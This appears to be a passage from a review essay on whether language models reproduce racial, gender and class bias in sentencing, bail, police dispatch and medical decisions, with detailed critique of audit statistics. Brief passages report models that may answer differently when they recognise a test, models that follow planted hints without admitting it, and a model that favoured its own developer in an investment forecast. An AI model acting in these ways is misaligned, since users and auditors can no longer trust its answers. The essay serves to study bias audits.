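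The rise alone does not prove that the model ignored the law, because extreme judges are easier to predict by any method. But an applicant who consulted such a model would mostly learn how the judge tends to rule, and little about whether the claim has merit.

A model can also predict rulings accurately from the way judges write. Judges usually write up the facts after deciding the case, so their wording can reveal the result. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examined 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. A model that used only the 4% of text features that revealed the outcome outperformed human experts. When the researchers hid those features, their models lost hardly any accuracy, so the models could also find legitimate signals.

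The facts in written criminal judgments often follow the prosecution's account, but most research on legal judgment prediction treats them as neutral, as *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) points out. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns of a similar problem earlier in a case: if a police officer's statement blames the victim, a model may repeat that language in its summary. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

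Bail decisions are also hard to check, because when a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) explains. *IBPS* (2025) presents a system that predicts Indian bail rulings and writes reasons for them, based on 150,430 High Court judgments. The system is meant to make bail faster and more consistent in a country where more than 75% of prisoners are awaiting trial, many of them poor. But if judges have refused bail to too many poor defendants, a model that does the same will look accurate. A model can even enlarge such a bias, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) found with racial bias in the COMPAS data.

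### Chinese sentences with one fact changed

These examples show how a model could inherit unfairness from courts. Hu and colleagues built JudiFair, a counterfactual audit of criminal sentencing, to test whether language models treat defendants unequally.

The researchers began with 1,100 Chinese judgments and a list of 65 labels, or features that should not affect sentencing. Some labels describe the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity, religion or wealth. Others describe the procedure, such as the judge's age, the level of the court or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Together the labels have 161 possible values. For each value, the researchers rewrote one sentence of the case and left the rest unchanged, so a defendant might have no savings in one version and a million yuan in another. This produced 1,100 × 161 = 177,100 case descriptions.

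The researchers excluded cases in which the law makes a feature relevant. For example, they did not vary the defendant's occupation in bribery cases, because bribery law treats officials differently. The prompt told each model to act as a judge and give a sentence in months, without explanation. In the main experiment, the researchers set the temperature to 0 to limit random variation.

They then estimated the effect of each label with a regression. In simplified notation, let $S_{iv}$ be the sentence in months that a model gives to version $v$ of case $i$:

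$$\ln(S_{iv}+1)=\gamma+\alpha_v+\beta_i+\varepsilon_{iv}$$

The term $\beta_i$, a fixed effect, accounts for everything that stays the same across versions of a case, such as the crime and the harm it caused. The coefficient $\alpha_v$ therefore measures how much the changed fact shifts the sentence compared with a reference version of the same case. The logarithm turns this shift into a proportion. For the Chinese model GLM 4, the coefficient for a defendant with no savings was −0.055, which means a sentence about 5% shorter than for a defendant with a million yuan, or about three months less on a five-year sentence.

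With so many labels, some effects will look significant by chance. One value of each label serves as the reference, which leaves 96 comparisons. At a significance threshold of 0.1, an unbiased model would produce about 9.6 significant results on average. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of getting $k$ or more is

$$P(K\geq k)=\sum_{j=k}^{96}\binom{96}{j}(0.1)^j(0.9)^{96-j}$$

By this test, 14 of the 15 models were significantly biased, with 19 to 39 significant results each. The exception, LFM 40B, had 12, a number that an unbiased model would reach about a quarter of the time. The table shows six of the models.

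| Model | Significant results out of 96 | Judgments where the answer changed | Average error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 39 | 17.3% | 48.0 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 30 | 13.4% | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 11.5% | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-32B | 22 | 55.1% | 46.3 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 19 | 18.6% | 69.7 |
| LFM 40B | 12 | 58.8% | 111.1 |

Demographic labels produced significant effects more often than other labels. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of the 13 models for which the researchers counted it, and the victim's age in only one. Labels about procedure had slightly more effect than labels about the crime and the people involved.

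### Whether the models copied the courts

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of human courts. The effect of court level is good evidence for this. Higher courts hear more serious cases, so they impose longer sentences. At least ten models gave a longer sentence when the description placed the same crime in a higher court, and the study's appendix lists no model that did the reverse. We would expect this from a model that had learned the correlation between court level and sentence length from past judgments, but not its cause.

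The evidence on defendants is much less convincing. The researchers' appendix lists longer sentences for women in six models and shorter ones in three, although they write that the models generally treat women more leniently, as earlier research found that people do. Six models gave shorter sentences to ethnic minority defendants, and two gave longer ones. Poor defendants received shorter sentences than rich ones in eight of the nine models with a listed effect. If Chinese courts are harsher to the poor and to minorities, most of these models show the opposite bias.

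Some effects cannot come from court records. LFM 7B, a small model, gave sentences about 40% shorter when the description said that the judge had no savings, and Chinese judgments do not record a judge's savings. JudiFair is therefore good evidence that irrelevant facts can change the sentence a model gives, but weak evidence that models repeat the courts' disparities between groups of defendants.

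The study claims that more accurate models are more biased. Across the 15 models, the correlation between average error and the number of significant results is about −0.70, and Hu and colleagues suggest that models that learn real sentencing patterns also learn the inequities in them. But the correlation depends heavily on LFM 40B, which had by far the largest error and the fewest significant results. Without it, the correlation weakens to about −0.42, which is not statistically significant with only 14 models. The most accurate model, DeepSeek R1-32B, had fewer significant results than average.

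The correlation also has a simpler explanation. Erratic answers lead to large errors, and they also make small biases hard to detect with a significance test. LFM 40B could be as biased as Phi 4 without the test showing it.

None of the models predicted sentences well. Their average error was about 65 months, and their average percentage error was 219%. Short sentences inflate the percentage, since predicting two years for a six-month sentence counts as a 300% error. Still, models this inaccurate have not learned the courts' practice closely, so the study cannot show how much bias an accurate model would inherit.

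The binomial test also overstates the certainty of the results, because the comparisons are not independent. They all use the same 1,100 judgments, and they often compare several values with the same reference version. For example, Mistral Small 3 gave longer sentences when the judge was Muslim, Buddhist or Christian than when the judge was an atheist. If the atheist version produced unusually short sentences by chance, that alone would create three significant results. Phi 4's 39 significant results would probably survive a large correction for this, but Mistral Small 3's 19 might not.

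The study also doesn't report how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated, although the researchers ran each prompt three times in a pilot to see how much the answers varied. We therefore can't tell how much of DeepSeek R1-32B's 55.1% rate of changed answers comes from the labels rather than from random variation. This matters less for the regression, because random changes tend to cancel out over many cases.

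Finally, the models were released between January 2024 and January 2025. Most are small or mid-sized, and the prompt stopped them from explaining their answers. The study found no sign that newer or larger models were fairer, but it covered only one year of releases and none of the strongest models of 2026.

### Judging people by their dialect

Defendants and witnesses also reveal their background in how they speak. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., *Nature*, 2024) adapted a method in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. Language models read text in either African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, or Standard American English, and then judged its author. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them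 to death, although the prompts never mentioned race.

The models in that study, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, but its main lesson is that their bias was hidden. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), they produced fairly positive descriptions of African Americans when the prompt named the race, but negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. The gap was widest in models trained on human feedback. This training had apparently reduced open prejudice without removing the underlying negative association.

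Newer models still associate African American English with negative traits. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated text in the dialect as less professional and its author as less educated, and 16 rated the author as less intelligent.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence, aggression and laziness. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair with the same meaning in both dialects. The gap in ratings between the dialects grew when the models saw both tweets together. Courts often make this kind of comparison, for example when two witnesses contradict each other. Naming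 the dialect increased the bias further, which differs from what Hofmann and colleagues had found.

These follow-ups measured how models rated speakers, not what verdicts they gave. A model that rates a witness as less intelligent may also rate the witness as less credible, but the follow-ups did not test this. It is unclear whether the newer models would convict speakers of African American English more often.

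### Police calls and the effect of ambiguity

A police dispatcher decides how quickly officers should respond to an emergency call, often from a short and confused description. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. The models rated each call on a five-level scale, based on one that US dispatch centres use, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response).

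The researchers wrote 15 pairs of call transcripts, five each for religious appearance, gender and race. In the religion and race pairs, one version mentioned a cue, such as a turban or the words "Black man", and the other did not. The gender pairs compared a woman with a man. Each model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, which produced 19,800 ratings in total.

The cues had almost no effect on the six calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, where the average gap between versions was 0.015 of a level. The average gap was 0.207 in the other nine calls, which covered matters such as loitering and past thefts. All 34 gaps of half a level or more came from these less clear calls. When a man left a backpack at a subway station and walked away quickly, signs that he was Muslim raised the urgency rating by an average of 0.385 of a level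 in English, with nine of the 11 models giving a higher rating.

The prompt helps to explain the difference. It defined the second-highest level as the one for violent events in progress, so the models had little to decide about a stabbing. It did not settle whether a commuter had forgotten the backpack or a bomber had left it, so the models had to rely on other cues in the transcript.

The same cue can matter in one case and not in another, because its effect depends on how likely the model already was to send officers urgently. For example, a cue that multiplies the odds of an urgent response by 1.5 would raise a 50% probability to 60%, but a 99% probability only to 99.3%.

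Ambiguity has a similar effect on people. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which human classifications were right 93% of the time for events in progress and 83% for other events. In court, too, discretion matters most in hard cases, because the law settles the easy ones. Lawyers and judges are also more likely to seek help with hard cases, so an audit of mostly easy cases would underestimate the bias that affects real decisions.

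The averages probably exaggerate the contrast somewhat because they include the size of each gap but not its direction. Random variation can therefore only increase them, and models are likely to vary more on unclear calls. The researchers limited this variation by adding the same opening and closing phrases to both versions. Consistent shifts in one direction, such as the one for the backpack, are stronger evidence.

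Some shifts did not match human prejudice. In a call about a person who had been followed home at night, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the urgency rating by 0.22 of a level in English. Seven of the 11 models shifted that way, the opposite of what a 2025 study by Pandey found in human dispatchers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its rating by two levels in Mandarin when a man loitering near a monument appeared to be Muslim. This may be over-correction, although the researchers say their data cannot show whether it is. The lower ratings can still do harm, because a caller in danger might wait longer for help after describing the suspect accurately.

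The gaps also varied with the language of the call. The average gender gap was 0.079 of a level in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while the average race gap was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. A police force that tested a model only in English could therefore miss much of the gender bias that Mandarin speakers would face.

### Whose idea of "reasonable" the models use

People without lawyers often need advice on vague legal rules, such as how much notice a landlord must give before entering a flat. Many of these rules require only what is "reasonable", and people disagree about what that means. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' answers to such questions with those of human respondents. The models' answers were often close to the human answers overall, but they agreed more with men, white people, older people and more educated people than with other respondents.

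A model can repeat a human disparity in this way while treating all users the same. If it gives everyone the same answer, and that answer reflects what educated older white men consider reasonable, a counterfactual audit that changes the user's race or sex will show no difference. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. When asked about the landlord's notice, almost all of the models answered 24 hours, so a tenant who consulted several chatbots might mistake one view of a vague standard for a fixed rule.

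## The case that much of the measured bias is noise or a product of the test

Sceptics accept that models change their answers when a tester changes the patient's details, but they object that the answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was twice given the same vignette about a patient with raised troponin and an abnormal electrocardiogram. It recommended intensive care on one run and not on the other. If one copy had said "man" and the other "woman", an audit would have counted this as a sex difference.

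Sceptics also argue that some repeatable differences come from the test itself. A tester may pick an unusual name, add a label that no doctor would write, or give one group slightly weaker cases. On this view, published flip rates mix bias with noise and faulty design, and few audits report enough to separate them.

### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often models change their decisions when the patient description stays the same (the noise floor). The models handled each case in stages, from triage and tests to prescribing and documentation. The study ran each of 16 invented vignettes ten times and compared six yes-or-no decisions between every pair of runs. For the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive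 care and 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug. The prompt did not define "caution", so the higher rate may partly reflect a vague question.

Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and the highest floor, so an auditor cannot guess one model's floor from another's. Setting the temperature to 0 removed all disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but answers from a model they reached over the internet still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Servers process many requests together, and the mix can change how the arithmetic rounds.

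Most of the noise came from a few close calls. In 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, the main model gave the same answer all ten times. Cues can also affect the answer most in close calls, as the police dispatch study found, so noise and bias tend to occur in the same cases.

This makes many published figures hard to interpret. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), for example, adding a race and sex to 150 medical exam questions changed 20.3% of the answers from six models, including GPT-4o mini and MedGemma 27B. That rate would be alarming for a model with a floor of 2.5% but unremarkable for one with a floor of 23.7%. The test program also described the patient as 45 years old whenever a question did not open with the patient's age, even if the case concerned a newborn, so some answers may have changed because the case no longer made sense.

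### A 12% flip rate on a 9% floor

In the earlier example of 200 chest-pain vignettes, the flip rate was 12%, or 24 changed recommendations. Suppose that rerunning identical prompts changes 9% of the answers, or 18. The difference of six, or 3%, is not a reliable count of the patients whose recommendations depended on sex.

With only 200 cases this is shaky, since the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from about 8% to 17% and so includes the floor. But subtraction would mislead even with unlimited cases. For a given vignette, let $p$ be the probability that the model recommends a heart test for the man and $q$ the probability for the woman. One run of each gives different answers with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two runs for the man differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two for the woman with probability $2q(1-q)$. Expanding these terms, Bellibatlu and colleagues obtain

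$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]+(q-p)^2$$

The expected flip rate is therefore the average of the two floors plus the square of the effect. If sex has no effect, the flip rate equals the floor, which is why the floor is the right comparison. But because the effect is squared, a small one barely raises the flip rate. If a model is 10 percentage points less likely to recommend the test for women, the flip rate rises by only 1 point.

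Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate can hide a large bias, as two invented models show. In 6 of the 200 vignettes, the first model always recommends the test for the man and never for the woman. Sex makes no difference in the other 194, where random variation brings the average floor to 9%. The second model always recommends the test for the man, but in 96 vignettes it recommends it for the woman in only three runs out of four. Both models have an expected flip rate of 12% and an average floor of 9%, so subtraction gives 3 points for each. But women get 3 fewer tests per 100 patients than men under the first model and 12 fewer under the second. If the tester had measured the second model's floor on women alone, it would have been 18%, and the flip rate would have seemed well below the noise.

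The direction of the changes is more informative. Noise moves answers both ways equally often, so if sex had no effect, 24 changes would split 20 to 4 or more unevenly in only about one audit in 650. The sceptics' argument therefore undermines flip rates reported without direction, such as those from JudiFair, but does much less to weaken evidence of a consistent shift in one direction, such as DeepSeek-V3.1's tendency to rate women as less urgent in triage.

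Averages over many answers are also fairly robust to noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the *Nature Medicine* team reran 100 vignettes five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Individual answers may still have changed often, but random changes would not explain why the same groups were repeatedly sent for mental health assessments, so a sceptic would have to attribute that result to the labels.

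### The pain audit of November 2026

Young and Matthews, who had reported the large flip rates in triage, designed their pain study to deal with both noise and faulty cues. They presented each case under eight identities, one for each combination of four races (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and two sexes. Some versions stated race and sex outright, and others gave only a name. They compared each of the other seven identities with a White man on the same case. They also matched the seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices, so that fewer differences would arise by chance.

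The researchers first tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on six cases such as a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. In a pilot, the text included the patient's pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. An audit built on those cases would have found no bias because the models were not assessing the patient's pain. The researchers replaced the rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

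None of the differences survived correction for the number of comparisons. Changing the name altered the decision to give a strong opioid about as often as rerunning the same prompt did:

| Model | Changed when the prompt stayed the same | Changed when the name changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 9.2% |

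Both columns compare runs with different seeds, which makes them a fair match.

Using two names per group also exposed a likely false result. Gemma 3 appeared to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. Other patients scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker on the ten-point scale, but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the study might have reported a bias against White men. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

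The second study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, as some models ran with different reasoning settings or numerical precision. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open-weight model released in October 2026. Besides the six original cases, most configurations answered 50 cases written by a clinician, for which the researchers used ten names per group. The models gave 58,080 answers in total.

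Of the 1,386 comparisons between identities, 25 passed the usual 0.05 significance threshold. None remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. When the researchers instead corrected within each configuration, six differences remained significant. All six favoured Black patients and appeared only when the case stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered Black men an opioid 10 percentage points more often than White men.

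A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so Young and Matthews also asked how large a difference their data could rule out. For pain ratings on the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point of zero, even allowing for uncertainty.

The opioid results are weaker. In the first study, the data could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, larger than the 11-point gap between men and women in the human emergency study described earlier. In the second, the margin had to be about 16 points to cover every difference on the clinician-written cases. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other groups could hardly be offered one more often. The expert's answer in all 50 cases was a low dose of an opioid, so the study could not show whether models wrongly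 refuse or wrongly prescribe opioids for some groups.

Young and Matthews did not preregister either study. The answers were short and followed a fixed format, unlike those in a long consultation. The panel also lacked the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, although both predate the tests. The evidence against a racial gap in pain ratings is therefore good for these models and this task, but only moderate for opioids.

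The choice of model affected the recommended dose much more than the patient's identity did. One model recommended the high dose for the White man in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%. Even the same model, Gemma 3, recommended the high dose about 24 percentage points more often through an online service than as a compressed copy on the researchers' computer, so an audit of one version may not apply to the other.

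### Thirty-six contrasts fixed in advance

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, chose their main test and 36 comparisons before collecting any data, so that they could not pick out interesting results afterwards. They tested five models from 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The models judged job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. Each model rated a file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four files at once.

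None of the 36 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In triage, the gap in ratings between Black and White names was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.021. The researchers tested whether their method could detect bias by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The ranking test could therefore have missed a small bias, though the ratings were much more precise.

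The study also produced two effects that had nothing to do with race. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. In standardised units this was almost twice the largest demographic effect, although the data were too imprecise to show that the two really differed. The other effect came from a scheduling error. One rewording of the hiring instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the researchers' schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

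Earlier hiring research suggests a more general weakness. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that match CVs to jobs can react as much to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender. This arbitrary treatment harms applicants, but removing racial stereotypes would not fix it.

### When the cue decides the conclusion

Names are only one way to signal race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four: a first name, an explicit statement, African American English, and earlier chats by a member of the group. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, whether an employer was breaking the law, or what salary to request. The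 right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Gender reversals also appeared in eight combinations. An auditor who used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

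Cues differ in their effect partly because models do not always detect them. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list. It almost never identified race from earlier chats. A name-based audit may therefore find no racial bias because the model did not associate the names with a race. This seriously limits the null results above, since neither Young and Matthews nor Vohra and Ravikiran checked what their models inferred from the names.

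Cues also change other features of the prompt. OLMo2 never classified a writer of African American English as Black, yet it showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It may have been responding to grammar or sentence length, so a sceptic could fairly say that this is not racial bias. The result still matters for decision support, because a Black patient who writes in that dialect would get different advice whatever the mechanism.

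### Guarded answers and recognised tests

Those who think the bias is real respond to the null results by noting that developers train models to be careful about race and gender, so an obvious label may produce a guarded answer that an ordinary case would not. The best support comes from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests were identical except for the names, the models usually split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When the requests also differed in content, which made the test less obvious, the gap rose to $121. Lukk also found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking them together.

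Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether that reversal would occur in hiring, lending and triage, and found that it did not. They also suggest another explanation for the equal splits: models may treat matching files equally because the files match, whether or not the models identify the task as a test. The models in their study tied every set of otherwise identical applications, including sets in which the applicants were of the same race and differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

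How often models appear to recognise a test depends on how researchers ask. Given a multiple-choice question about the purpose of a request, the five models classified every obvious racial comparison as a fairness test. They also chose that answer for 70% of the disguised comparisons and 74% of similar comparisons with no racial contrast, so the question itself was prompting the answer. When they described the purpose in their own words, they identified 89% of the obvious tests, 2% of the disguised ones and none of the single applications. This is evidence against the theory that models guard their answers when they recognise a test, because they showed no detectable bias in the disguised tests, which they apparently did not recognise. However, a model's description of a prompt may not reveal everything that influenced its answer.

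The evidence is mixed on whether explicit labels hide bias. In the pain audit, the small advantage for Black patients was weaker when only a name indicated race, as we would expect if labels prompt the model to be especially careful. But *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found stronger bias with highly explicit cues than with subtler ones, so labels may sometimes create bias.

The more convincing reply is that a null result applies only to the task tested. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) found that Google's Gemma favoured applicants with White names for university admission, with a 15% gap between Black and White applicants. This earlier study tested a different decision, so it does not contradict the pain audit's finding for Gemma 3.

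A model can also pass a familiar test for non-demographic bias and still be biased on a question the test doesn't include. Many older tests planted a hint in the prompt to see whether a model would follow it without admitting so. According to *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), recent models often ignore such hints. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, its developer, than when the investment was in OpenAI.

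### What laboratories report

Companies that develop models run their own bias tests and summarise them in system cards, the safety reports published with new releases. In the summary of its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that both models perform similarly to earlier ones on prompts about "bias and integrity". Anthropic reports the same for Claude Sonnet 5, whose overall performance on safeguards was comparable to Sonnet 4.6's.

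These statements are weak evidence about medicine or law. A new model can match the previous one because both are fair or because both have the same bias. "Bias and integrity" is a broad category, and a model could do well in it but still rate two patients' pain unequally. For Sonnet 5, Vohra and Ravikiran's audit is more informative because it measures a specific decision and reports how large a bias it could have missed.

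OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It warns that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the result alongside evidence that the model recognises evaluations. The same caution applies to bias tests.

### An audit both sides could accept

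Much of this dispute is about method, and better audits could settle parts of it. An audit should use cases like those the model will handle in practice, including close calls, and keep them the same for every group. It should signal identity in several ways that occur in real records, with several names per group, and check what the model infers from each. Tonneau and colleagues' reversals and Young and Matthews' result for Greg Baker both show what can go wrong without these steps.

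The tester should then run each version repeatedly, in random order, at the settings the hospital or court will use. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate for each decision next to the floors for both versions, and separately testing the direction of the changes. This requires far more cases than many audits have. With a floor of 8.7%, a tester would need about 289 cases to expect even 25 changed answers when identity has no effect.

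Before collecting data, the tester should also choose the main comparisons and decide how large a difference would matter to a patient or defendant. The tester can then test the audit by planting a bias of that size, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. A null result should reassure people only if the audit can detect the planted bias. If it can, and the null result holds across cues and question formats, the sceptics have a strong case for that model and task. A consistent disadvantage under the same conditions would be equally strong evidence against them.

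Providers can update online models without notice, so a hospital would have to repeat the audit whenever the model or its settings might have changed. Repeating it is affordable when the answers are short and the models are inexpensive. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for all the responses they bought from commercial services.

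## The case that models are more impartial than human judges and doctors

Audits compare a model's answers with one another, not with the decisions of the doctor or judge who would otherwise handle the case, and who may be more biased than the model. People who defend the use of models therefore argue that a bias should count against a model only if it is larger than that professional's bias. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated women as less urgent more often than it did men, but a hospital would also want to know how often its own nurses do so with otherwise identical patients.

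Few studies give the same cases to people and models. The best known come from law, where researchers had already run controlled experiments on judges and could give a model the same materials.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 against federal judges

The older of two experiments, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal from an international tribunal. It varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than sympathy. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. This gap is large, although Posner's 2026 lecture described the influence of sympathy as marginal. It is also imprecise,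 because only 31 judges took part. With about 15 judges per defendant, the margin of error is roughly 30 percentage points either way.

For *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o. The model was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy, the reverse of the judges' pattern. To try to make it behave more like the judges, Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another prompt told it to consider sympathy (*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). GPT-4o sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always treated them as legally irrelevant.

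The other experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024), asked 61 federal judges to decide which state's law governed a claim from a car accident. Some judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The accident happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse, and the choice between those two states' laws determined whether damages were capped. The experiment also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

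Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of its decisions, while the judges followed it in 52% of theirs. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, although some other models did. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account of the lecture, some judges got the facts wrong as well as the law.

The judges were probably not guessing, although their score of 52% is close to chance with only two states to choose from. Klerman and Spamann noticed that many of them awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap, and a judge who always did so would be right in half of the versions. Spamann and Klerman also found some bias towards plaintiffs in general, but none towards the more sympathetic party. Only the smaller of the two human experiments therefore found the bias towards sympathetic parties that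 GPT-4o avoided.

GPT-5 also got its perfect score on a question that suits it, one with a correct answer that followed from a short chain of rules. A busy judge might well leave such a question to a clerk. Both human studies were published before the models used to repeat them were released, so the training data may have included descriptions of the cases. The result is good evidence that a strong model applies a clear rule more reliably than a judge working alone for 50 minutes. It is much weaker evidence about cases in which the rule is unclear or the witnesses disagree.

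### When departing from a rule is good judgement

Posner and Saran do not conclude that courts should replace judges with GPT. In a 2025 *ABI Journal* discussion of their war crimes study, Norton, a bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, quote its argument that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". Judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a morally or socially bad result. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, but similarly notes that a flexible standard gives judges discretion and that some of these "errors" may be proper uses of it.

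Posner and Saran also point out that GPT-4o decided much as law students had in the same experiment. They argue that GPT-4o must therefore be a worse judge than professionals, unless the students are better judges too. This assumes that judges differ from students because experience has improved their judgement. But experience could also make people more willing to act on sympathy and better at justifying it afterwards.

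How far the caveat excuses the judges depends on the case. In the accident case, a judge who ignores a cap on damages may think it unfair that an injured person should bear the loss. Others will say the legislature should decide that, but the judge's reason at least bears on the dispute. The judges' decisions in the war crimes case are harder to defend. Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. If the judges had consciously decided to show mercy, we would expect some of them to say so. When a judge leaves a reason out of the written decision, an appeal court cannot review it and the next defendant cannot ask for the same treatment.

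A judge who dislikes a rule can also apply it and state her objection. Norton says that if the law and the evidence compel a bad result, she will "hold my nose and do it", perhaps adding a footnote that explains her objection or asking the higher court to reconsider. A model could also apply the rule and point out that the outcome looks unjust, leaving the judge to decide whether to depart from the rule.

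### Evidence in a different order

Sympathy is only one of the things that can sway a decision. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested two others, the order of the evidence and the habit of forming a view halfway through. Neither should matter. If $E_1$ is the incriminating evidence and $E_2$ the exonerating evidence, Bayes' rule gives the odds of guilt as

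$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\text{innocent}\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\times\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid\text{guilty})}{P(E_1,E_2\mid\text{innocent})}$$

and swapping $E_1$ with $E_2$ changes nothing on the right-hand side.

The researchers used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each had a statement of the charges, a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence. The model read the two passages in either order, then rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half of the trials, it also gave a rating after the first passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each completed 720 trials. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, in which 120 Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people made 715 final judgements on the same cases.

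The table gives approximate effects in points on the ten-point scale, calculated from the average ratings in each condition.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | People |
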